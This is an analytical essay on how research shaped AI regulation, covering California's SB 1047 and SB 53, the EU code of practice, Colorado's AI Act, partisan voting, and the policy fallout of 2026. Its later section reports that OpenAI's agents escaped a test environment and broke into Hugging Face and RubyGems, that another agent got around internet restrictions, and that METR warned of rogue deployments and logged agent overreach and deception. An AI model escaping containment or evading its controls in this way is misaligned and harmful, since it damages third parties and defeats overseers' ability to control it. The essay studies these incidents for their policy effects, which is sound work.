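Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, used the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches catastrophic risks, co-sponsored the bill, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. One of those Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, claimed in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

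Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. On the same day he announced that three scholars would help the state develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed the bill and had founded an AI company.

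Their final report appeared in June 2025. Wiener put many of its recommendations into a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Li, Cuéllar and Chayes's report | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Avoid relying on compute alone | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
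| Safety plans | Write, publish and follow one | Publish safety practices | Publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban proposed | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Not recommended | Not required |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Encourage independent assessment and protect outside testers | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
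| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |

The drafts of SB 53 are useful evidence of the report's influence. In early 2025, the bill contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both taken from SB 1047. In July, weeks after the final report, Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The legislature also credited the working group in the enacted law's opening findings, which is unusual for an American statute.

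But Wiener did not learn these ideas from the report, since he had put versions of them in SB 1047 a year earlier. The report seems to have mattered because the governor had chosen the experts who wrote it. Once they had recommended transparency and incident reporting, Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that required both. This is close to Weiss's political model, since the report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill but didn't persuade Wiener that AI needed regulation.

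It is harder to tell whether the report is the reason parts of the bill are weaker. Neither the report nor SB 53 includes the ban on releasing dangerous models or the shutdown requirement. But Wiener might have dropped these provisions even without the report, because he needed the signature of a governor who had just vetoed them. The report did favour independent checks on developers, but companies had something to lose from them. Despite the experts' support, a requirement for outside audits from 2030 was dropped before the bill's final passage.

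The largest developers already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law adds little to their obligations, and Anthropic endorsed it. The main threat to the law is now federal preemption. A bill in Congress would stop states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

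### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Many people agreed, including a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted governments to wait until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, including Li, made a more careful academic argument in a 2024 web article. They wrote that if a policy would commit a government heavily, the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

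Casper and colleagues replied that this standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence. Companies decide what to disclose about their models, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure in a laboratory, which leaves out many effects on society. And some disasters come without warning in the data, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions.

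Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what a developer may do with an AI system, for instance by forbidding its release. *Process* regulation governs how the developer goes about it, for instance by requiring tests, records and incident reports. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

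Suppose a type of model has a 5% chance of causing damage of 100, and a ban would prevent the damage but cost 10. The ban is not worth adopting yet, because it prevents only 5 in damage on average. Suppose also that a reporting rule costs 0.5 and would reveal in time whether the danger is real. The government would then ban the model only if it was dangerous, saving 90 after the cost of the ban. With a 5% chance of danger, that is worth 4.5 on average, or 4 after paying for the reports. In this invented case, someone who demands strong evidence before a ban should still want the reporting rule at once.

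Bommasani and his co-authors largely accept this. In 2025, they published a fuller version of their case with Cuéllar, Chayes and Scott Singer, who had all worked on the California report. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They also cited the tobacco industry's delays as a warning. Casper and colleagues wrote before this version appeared, so their criticism that the case was too vague to guide anyone applies only to the 2024 article.

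The main remaining disagreement is about what a government should do when it cannot get good evidence in time. Bommasani and his co-authors suggest "if-then" plans, in which people who disagree about a danger agree in advance how to respond if certain evidence appears. These plans work well for dangers that develop slowly and can be measured, but badly for a danger whose first clear evidence is a catastrophe. The United States adopted its first ozone rule before there was proof of harm, but that rule cost little.

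Motives are also disputed. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta. The authors added a note that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. The 2025 version lists such ties. Officials should know about such interests when they weigh an argument for waiting, though an undisclosed interest does not make the argument wrong.

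Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks are real. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, which was to set up a government institute to study AI.

### The EU code and the International AI Safety Report

The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. Three of the experts had argued about thresholds and evidence in earlier papers. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Anderljung and Bommasani were vice-chairs of other groups.

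The code came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers that sign must test for these risks before release, and usually involve independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

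Critics noticed that the wording became weaker between drafts. The third draft, for instance, moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers must assess to one they could consider. So bargaining weakened the text despite its academic chairs, but the requirement to test for catastrophic risks remained.

The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans, fared worse. These duties fall on ordinary companies as well as AI developers. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies agreed on a delay in May 2026. The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028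 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not repeal the duties, but it gives opponents more time to seek a repeal.

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the report is written. Ninety-six experts wrote the first full edition, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and the United Nations. The writers have full control over the content. They choose sources for their originality, influence and transparency, and may use work that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

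In return for this independence, the report may not recommend policies such as bans or licensing. It can only state whether a risk exists and how good the evidence is. The first edition found that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and violations of privacy. It found only partial evidence on cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment and loss of control, and left governments to decide how to act on it.

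The report's documented influence on governments is mostly indirect. The California working group cited it, and SB 53 credits the working group, which is the kind of chain that Cao and colleagues traced. In Europe, Bengio and Daniel Privitera, one of the report's lead writers, worked together on the code's safety chapter. Their expertise clearly went into the text, but they could have contributed it without the report. No government seems to have publicly attributed a decision to the report.

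Bommasani thinks the report differs from the IPCC's climate assessments because it gathers evidence and records existing agreement, while the IPCC also brings scientists together to argue until they agree or can state exactly how they differ. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, organise these debates for AI, though he admits that AI companies fund and attend it heavily. He rejects the international summits for this role because he thinks they are too political. Vice President Harris told the 2023 summit that the United States would address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the 2025 Paris summit, where the report appeared, Vice President Vance talked about opportunity instead.

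Unlike the official assessments on ozone and tobacco, the AI report cannot draw on experts who agree about the central danger.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 required developers of "high-risk" systems, and the companies using them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. High-risk systems were those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The companies using them also had to manage risks and assess each system's impact.

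A large body of research had found bias in such systems. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same year, the AI Now Institute proposed that public agencies carry out "algorithmic impact assessments" before using such software. Colorado's legislators extended a similar duty to private companies. The Act is hard to tie to any one study, though, so this looks like conceptual use of research.

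Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with misgivings about its complexity and soon set up a group to revise it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Companies lobbied against it, and both xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued to block it. In April a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a restraining order, but the state's attorney general had requested it jointly with xAI, so the state had stopped defending the Act's start date before any judge ruled on the Act's merits.

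On 14 May Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The 2024 Act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so nobody will learn whether it would have reduced discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) compares the two laws.

| Dropped | Kept or added |
|---|---|
| The duty of care against discrimination | Notice to people when software materially influences a decision about them |
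| Risk-management programmes | An explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against them |
| Impact assessments | A right to correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider |
| Notices to the attorney general about high-risk systems | Technical documents from developers to the companies that use their systems |

The new law takes effect in January 2027. Individuals cannot sue under it, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act.

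Casper and colleagues argue that process regulation has little downside, but companies fought impact assessments, which are a form of it, as too burdensome. The argument is stronger for frontier developers, which are few and rich, than for every employer that uses software to sort applications. Colorado also gave up the provisions that would have produced evidence of discrimination. Rejected applicants will now receive an explanation, but without testing across thousands of applicants, neither they nor the state can easily see a pattern of discrimination.

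Goodwin lists the EU's agreement to delay its own rules among the concerns that led Colorado to set up the committee behind the new law. This is doubtful because the EU reached its agreement only days before Polis signed the law. But the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, and that proposal may well have encouraged opponents in Colorado.

### How AI became a partisan issue

The new Colorado law passed by an overwhelming majority. Its sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who had sponsored the original 2024 law, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Party loyalty did not decide the vote. Jacobson and colleagues studied why some earlier AI laws divided legislators by party and others did not.

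A survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, drew answers from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But two thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

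Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing the parties than for measuring what legislators in general believed.

Jacobson and colleagues also examined four cases in which states had passed AI regulation.

| Case | What it regulated | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous, after the sponsor dropped a requirement to prove the software free of bias |
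| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | AI in hiring | Both parties for notice and consent; some Republicans against a later duty to report applicants' race |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers' use of data and algorithms | On party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition by police and schools | Most Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

Legislators in both parties supported transparency, but they split over bills that imposed heavier duties on business and bills that concerned racial discrimination, an issue on which the parties already disagreed. Bipartisan support for mild rules may therefore have been misleading. Some Democrats saw notice and consent as a first step, while some Republicans may have accepted it to prevent stricter rules.

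The two Colorado cases offer limited evidence about researchers' influence. No academic testified on the insurance bill, where twelve civil rights and consumer groups faced ten insurance associations. Six academics testified or submitted evidence on the facial recognition bill, all in favour of restrictions, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. In the survey, both parties ranked academics second among the people to consult on ethical questions about AI.

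However, the academics may not have been decisive. The facial recognition law restricted public agencies, so few businesses stood to lose from it. Only two witnesses opposed it, and police representatives were divided. In Idaho, the bail industry was the bill's strongest supporter and helped write it. The industry feared losing business if risk assessments led judges to release more defendants without bail.

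The study covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often party conflict stopped a bill. It does suggest that researchers will win bipartisan support more easily for transparency rules than for fairness rules. Later events roughly fit this, as California enacted transparency rules for frontier developers and Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to inform people. But commercial interests can also divide a party. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 was a Democrat, as were the members of Congress who urged him to do so, and many of those members represented districts where AI companies employ people.

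### The five rules compared

| Rule | Commercial interests | State interests | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Against: Nvidia loses sales | Strongly in favour: holds back a rival | Ban on the best chips stands; the government loosened sales of older ones and then tightened remote access |
| Compute thresholds | Mild opposition: few companies covered, small ones exempt | Some value: tells governments who is training large models | Revoked in the federal order; in force in the EU and California |
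| SB 53 | Mild opposition; Anthropic in favour | California wants oversight without losing the industry | In force, without SB 1047's strictest duties |
| EU code and high-risk duties | Most large developers accept the code; many companies oppose the high-risk duties | Europe wants control over foreign models but fears falling behind | Code in use; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Strongly against: affects employers, lenders and insurers | Little in favour; the federal government sued | Replaced before it took effect |

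The rule that best served one country's rivalry with another has lasted despite strong commercial opposition. The Colorado Act, which commercial interests and the federal government opposed, lost most of its substance. Rules that cover a few large developers fell between these two outcomes, surviving in a form those developers could tolerate. This pattern fits Stigler's account of industry influence and Haas's account of expert influence about equally well.

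These five cases don't establish what share of research-based rules survive. Like the ozone and tobacco cases, they are a selected sample, which leaves out the many proposals that no legislator introduced. Even if the five were a random sample and three had survived, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

The cases also overlap, because the same threshold appears in Biden's order and both California bills, and a few people, including Bengio, Bommasani and Anderljung, worked on several of the texts or the research behind them. The count depends on how rules are grouped and classified, and on when it is made. Compute thresholds are one rule in this table but could count as three, of which two survive, and SB 53 could count as a success or as the remains of a failed bill. A count made in January 2026 would have listed the chip controls as weakening and Colorado's Act as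 still due to take effect that June.

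## What changed after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Researchers had already warned about this kind of behaviour. The timing of government action helps show whether the break-in mattered more than the warnings. It probably did if governments began to act only afterwards, but people may be giving it too much credit if they were already acting. However, only five months had passed by December, and an election took place during that time.

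### Warnings and laws before July

METR, the testing institute, came closest to forecasting the intrusion. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make one highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception, though the list does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

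The four companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the project silently, and METR admitted that its working relationships with them affected some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

The White House was meanwhile trying to prevent state regulation of AI. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In March the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI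 broadly (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat state laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflicted with federal regulation.

Several states legislated anyway. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although a technology trade group had asked him in May to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). New York finalised its RAISE Act in the spring. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a safety law for frontier models, before June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

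In Congress, too, members of both parties had aired fears about AI that turned "toward the existential" at a House roundtable in April (Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year ban.

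The draft's safety rules seem to have come partly from research, but indirectly. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who thought the rules drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and California's legislature had credited an expert report for its law. Any influence research had by this route came before the July intrusion.

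### From the intrusion to the White House accord

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the intrusion, which took place about a week earlier. Three days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that contained the safety rules from their June draft. Most of the bill predates the intrusion, since it was already public in June. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, so Obernolte and Trahan had at most two days to react to OpenAI's conclusion.

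One power in the July bill may have been new. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). Her office's summary of the June draft lists definitions of safety incidents and independent verifiers but not of imminent risk. The bill's drafters probably added the power between June and late July, though two days is very little time to devise it.

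On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They wrote that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

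thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff totals from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger, but its mild wording probably explains why so many people with careers in the industry could sign.

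Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single company could risk slowing down alone. But a company that would slow down if it knew its rivals were doing the same is in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It lacks a way to check on them, and the letter's request would cover verification, among other tools.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings about the intrusion on the same day as two outside research organisations (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR then called for deeper investigations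 in which outsiders could rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI had allowed an unusual amount of access, but no law required it to, and it could decide how much to allow next time.

The companies' pauses were also voluntary. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported halting outside cybersecurity tests. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

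Several more warnings and promises followed in September. The lead sponsors of the three state laws on frontier models called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the companies to coordinate a slowdown and wrote that such efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper that month with company scientists, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. On 25 September, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI.

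Four days later Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

### The new Congress and the fight over state laws

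On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan then began rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The three versions differ most on state laws.

| | Draft of 4 June | Bill of 23 July | Trahan's revision, November |
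|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Audit of large developers every six months | Yearly audit of large developers; continuing assessment of the very largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Expanded |
| State laws | Three-year freeze on rules for how companies build models | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Stricter state laws survive; weaker ones give way |

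Lawyers call the November approach to state laws *floor preemption*, because federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed. This approach removes most of what companies would have gained from the bill, because a developer might still have to satisfy several states. Under the July version, it could have followed one set of rules on these subjects. Courts would also have to decide when a state law is stricter, which isn't obvious if, for example, a state requires fewer audits but faster incident reports than federal law.

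The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it or someone reintroduces it. Other lawmakers want federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, or a "kill switch" that lets a company stop its AI systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The Associated Press found no consensus on which of these ideas would reach a final bill.

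Trump opposes binding limits that could slow the industry, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans want tighter rules, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but that is far short of a two-thirds majority.

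| Measure | Status in December 2026 | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | 2025 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law | Legislature passed it before June 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Law | Legislature passed it by May 2026 |
| Company pauses | Voluntary | August 2026 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | September 2026 |
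| US–China dialogue | Talks without agreed limits | September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | June 2026, as a draft |

Every law in this table was under way before the July intrusion, and everything that began afterwards is voluntary or still only under discussion. This comparison is a slightly unfair test of the intrusion's effect, because many state legislatures finish their work by early summer and Congress rarely passes anything important in five months. Even so, the intrusion cannot have caused laws that legislatures had already passed. Because the dates differ so much, the accord and the state laws may have different explanations.

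### Whether the incidents made earlier research believable

The events at OpenAI fit this explanation best. METR had reported that rogue deployments were plausible, and within months OpenAI paused training and let METR's staff investigate on its premises. The incident may have drawn attention to earlier warnings, as the ozone hole did. The new House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress, and this work looks more urgent since July.

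Research had identified the general danger before the intrusion, but even specialists had not expected this form of it so soon. One of the investigators wrote in a post for Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her.

Officials might also have reacted the same way without any earlier research, since a break-in by AI agents is alarming even to someone who has never heard of METR. A legislator who had dismissed researchers' warnings before July and later relied on them to justify a vote would be better evidence that research influenced policy.

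Publicity made a difference. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, but the public learned of it only in September, from a *Wall Street Journal* report. While the attack was secret, it could not have made anyone outside OpenAI take the research more seriously. Mandatory incident reports would therefore affect politics as well as safety, because companies could no longer choose which failures officials hear about.

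The FRONTIER Act fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window in one respect, because its sponsors had a proposal ready when the problem became prominent. But the bill has not yet become law. The intrusion also didn't make every provision stricter, since the July version required compliance audits half as often as the June draft.

Washington acted faster that autumn on a scandal involving China than it had on the Hugging Face intrusion, which had led to no binding federal safety rule after nearly five months. In late October *The New York Times* reported on links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. Officials had probably begun drafting it before the scandal, since eighteen days is very little time to write one. A week later the department blacklisted seven Asian companies.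 Leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip restrictions to a defence bill.

### Whether company leaders mattered more than academics

The accord is the best evidence for the influence of company leaders. Trump had resisted state rules that academics supported, but he signed the accord with the chief executives two months after the employees' letter and 17 days after Amodei's essay. It relied on commitments the companies were willing to make. Obernolte's Democratic colleague Sam Liccardo said in September that large developers and safety advocates both already supported outside audits, and he expected that part of the debate to move quickly (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

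The state lawmakers' letter in September suggests that insiders had also changed how officials described the problem. The lawmakers wrote of the need to "pace the frontier", the phrase company employees had used in July. This looks like conceptual use, and it is easier to date than most examples.

Research may also have influenced Trahan's November revision. In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The July letter concerned the same danger, and the revised bill would require disclosures and audits for it. The Hugging Face intrusion was a different kind of failure, so it doesn't easily explain this addition. If Trahan got the idea from the companies, research did reach a bill's text, but that research came from a company the bill would regulate.

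Earlier warnings from company leaders are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023, and last year Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four, but Washington imposed no binding limits in response to either. Something besides the leaders' opinions must therefore have changed in 2026, and the incidents are an obvious candidate.

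Academics and company scientists wrote the September paper together, so it cannot be used to separate the two groups' influence. The companies also did not get everything they asked for. The US–China dialogue comes closest to the international effort described in the employees' letter, but the two presidents had many other reasons to meet. The accord offers audits at American companies but no way to slow development across countries. Company support seems to have helped most with measures that required the president to give up little.

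### Whether voters moved the politicians

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI before the intrusion. An Annenberg survey from early 2026 found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. In the spring, Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* quoted a Quinnipiac poll in which the figure was 74%. In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". The questions differ, so these polls cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

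Voters were already worried when legislators passed the state laws, so public opinion fits those laws better than the incidents do. But voters were often worried about something else, such as energy costs. According to The American Prospect (2025), Democrats did well in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia in November 2025 by attacking those costs, which they blamed partly on data centres.

The election explains the change to the FRONTIER Act better than anything that happened in July. Trahan had accepted limits on state laws in both June and July, before and after the intrusion became public. She dropped most of them on 19 November, 16 days after her party won the House. She may have done so less because of what voters thought about AI than because she would no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill there. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily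 on their choice of candidate, but they had many other reasons to vote against the president's party.

Congress then passed a bill that would speed up approvals for data centres and other projects on federal land. It cleared the Senate on 20 November with 14 Democratic votes and the House on 1 December with 46 (KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026)). This Democratic support suggests that voters' anger about data centres did not strongly influence politicians. But the bill also covered renewable energy, and the outgoing Congress voted on it, so the new members' votes will be a better test.

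### Whether the companies had their own reasons to slow down

In their *American Prospect* article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want to slow down because they are spending so much money. A company that cuts spending alone may lose customers to a rival, but if all the large developers slow down together, each can save money and keep its position. Wimbish and Dayen describe the companies' efforts to coordinate as the beginnings of a cartel. They think officials should use existing laws instead of panicking.

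Some of the September dates support them. On the weekend that Amodei called for a slower pace and for letting the largest companies coordinate, OpenAI's Sam Altman ruled out selling shares to the public this year. He cited safety, but weak finances could also have made it a bad time to seek new investors.

The earlier dates fit a financial explanation less well. The companies had been spending heavily for years, but OpenAI first paused a few weeks after its agents' attack. A two-week pause also saves little for a company that has committed to long-term payments for computing power. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly when Amodei wrote his essay, and the company later filed for its own share sale. Postponing a share sale is also an odd way for OpenAI to deal with a shortage of cash.

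The companies had another private reason to pause, one that doesn't depend on any theory about their spending. A developer whose agents break into other companies may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract stricter laws, so it serves its own interest by stopping to repair its safeguards. On this reading, the incident and the commercial incentive both gave the companies reason to pause, just as the 1988 ozone findings and DuPont's own interests may both have given it reason to stop making CFCs.

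Wimbish and Dayen's explanation would be more convincing if the companies agreed to train fewer models but did no additional safety work, or if they slowed down only when money was short. It would look weak if they kept paying for safeguards and outside evaluators while a rival was catching up. Even if it is right about the accord and the calls for coordination, it cannot explain rules that passed despite the industry's objections, such as Connecticut's, or Trahan's decision to let stricter state laws stand.
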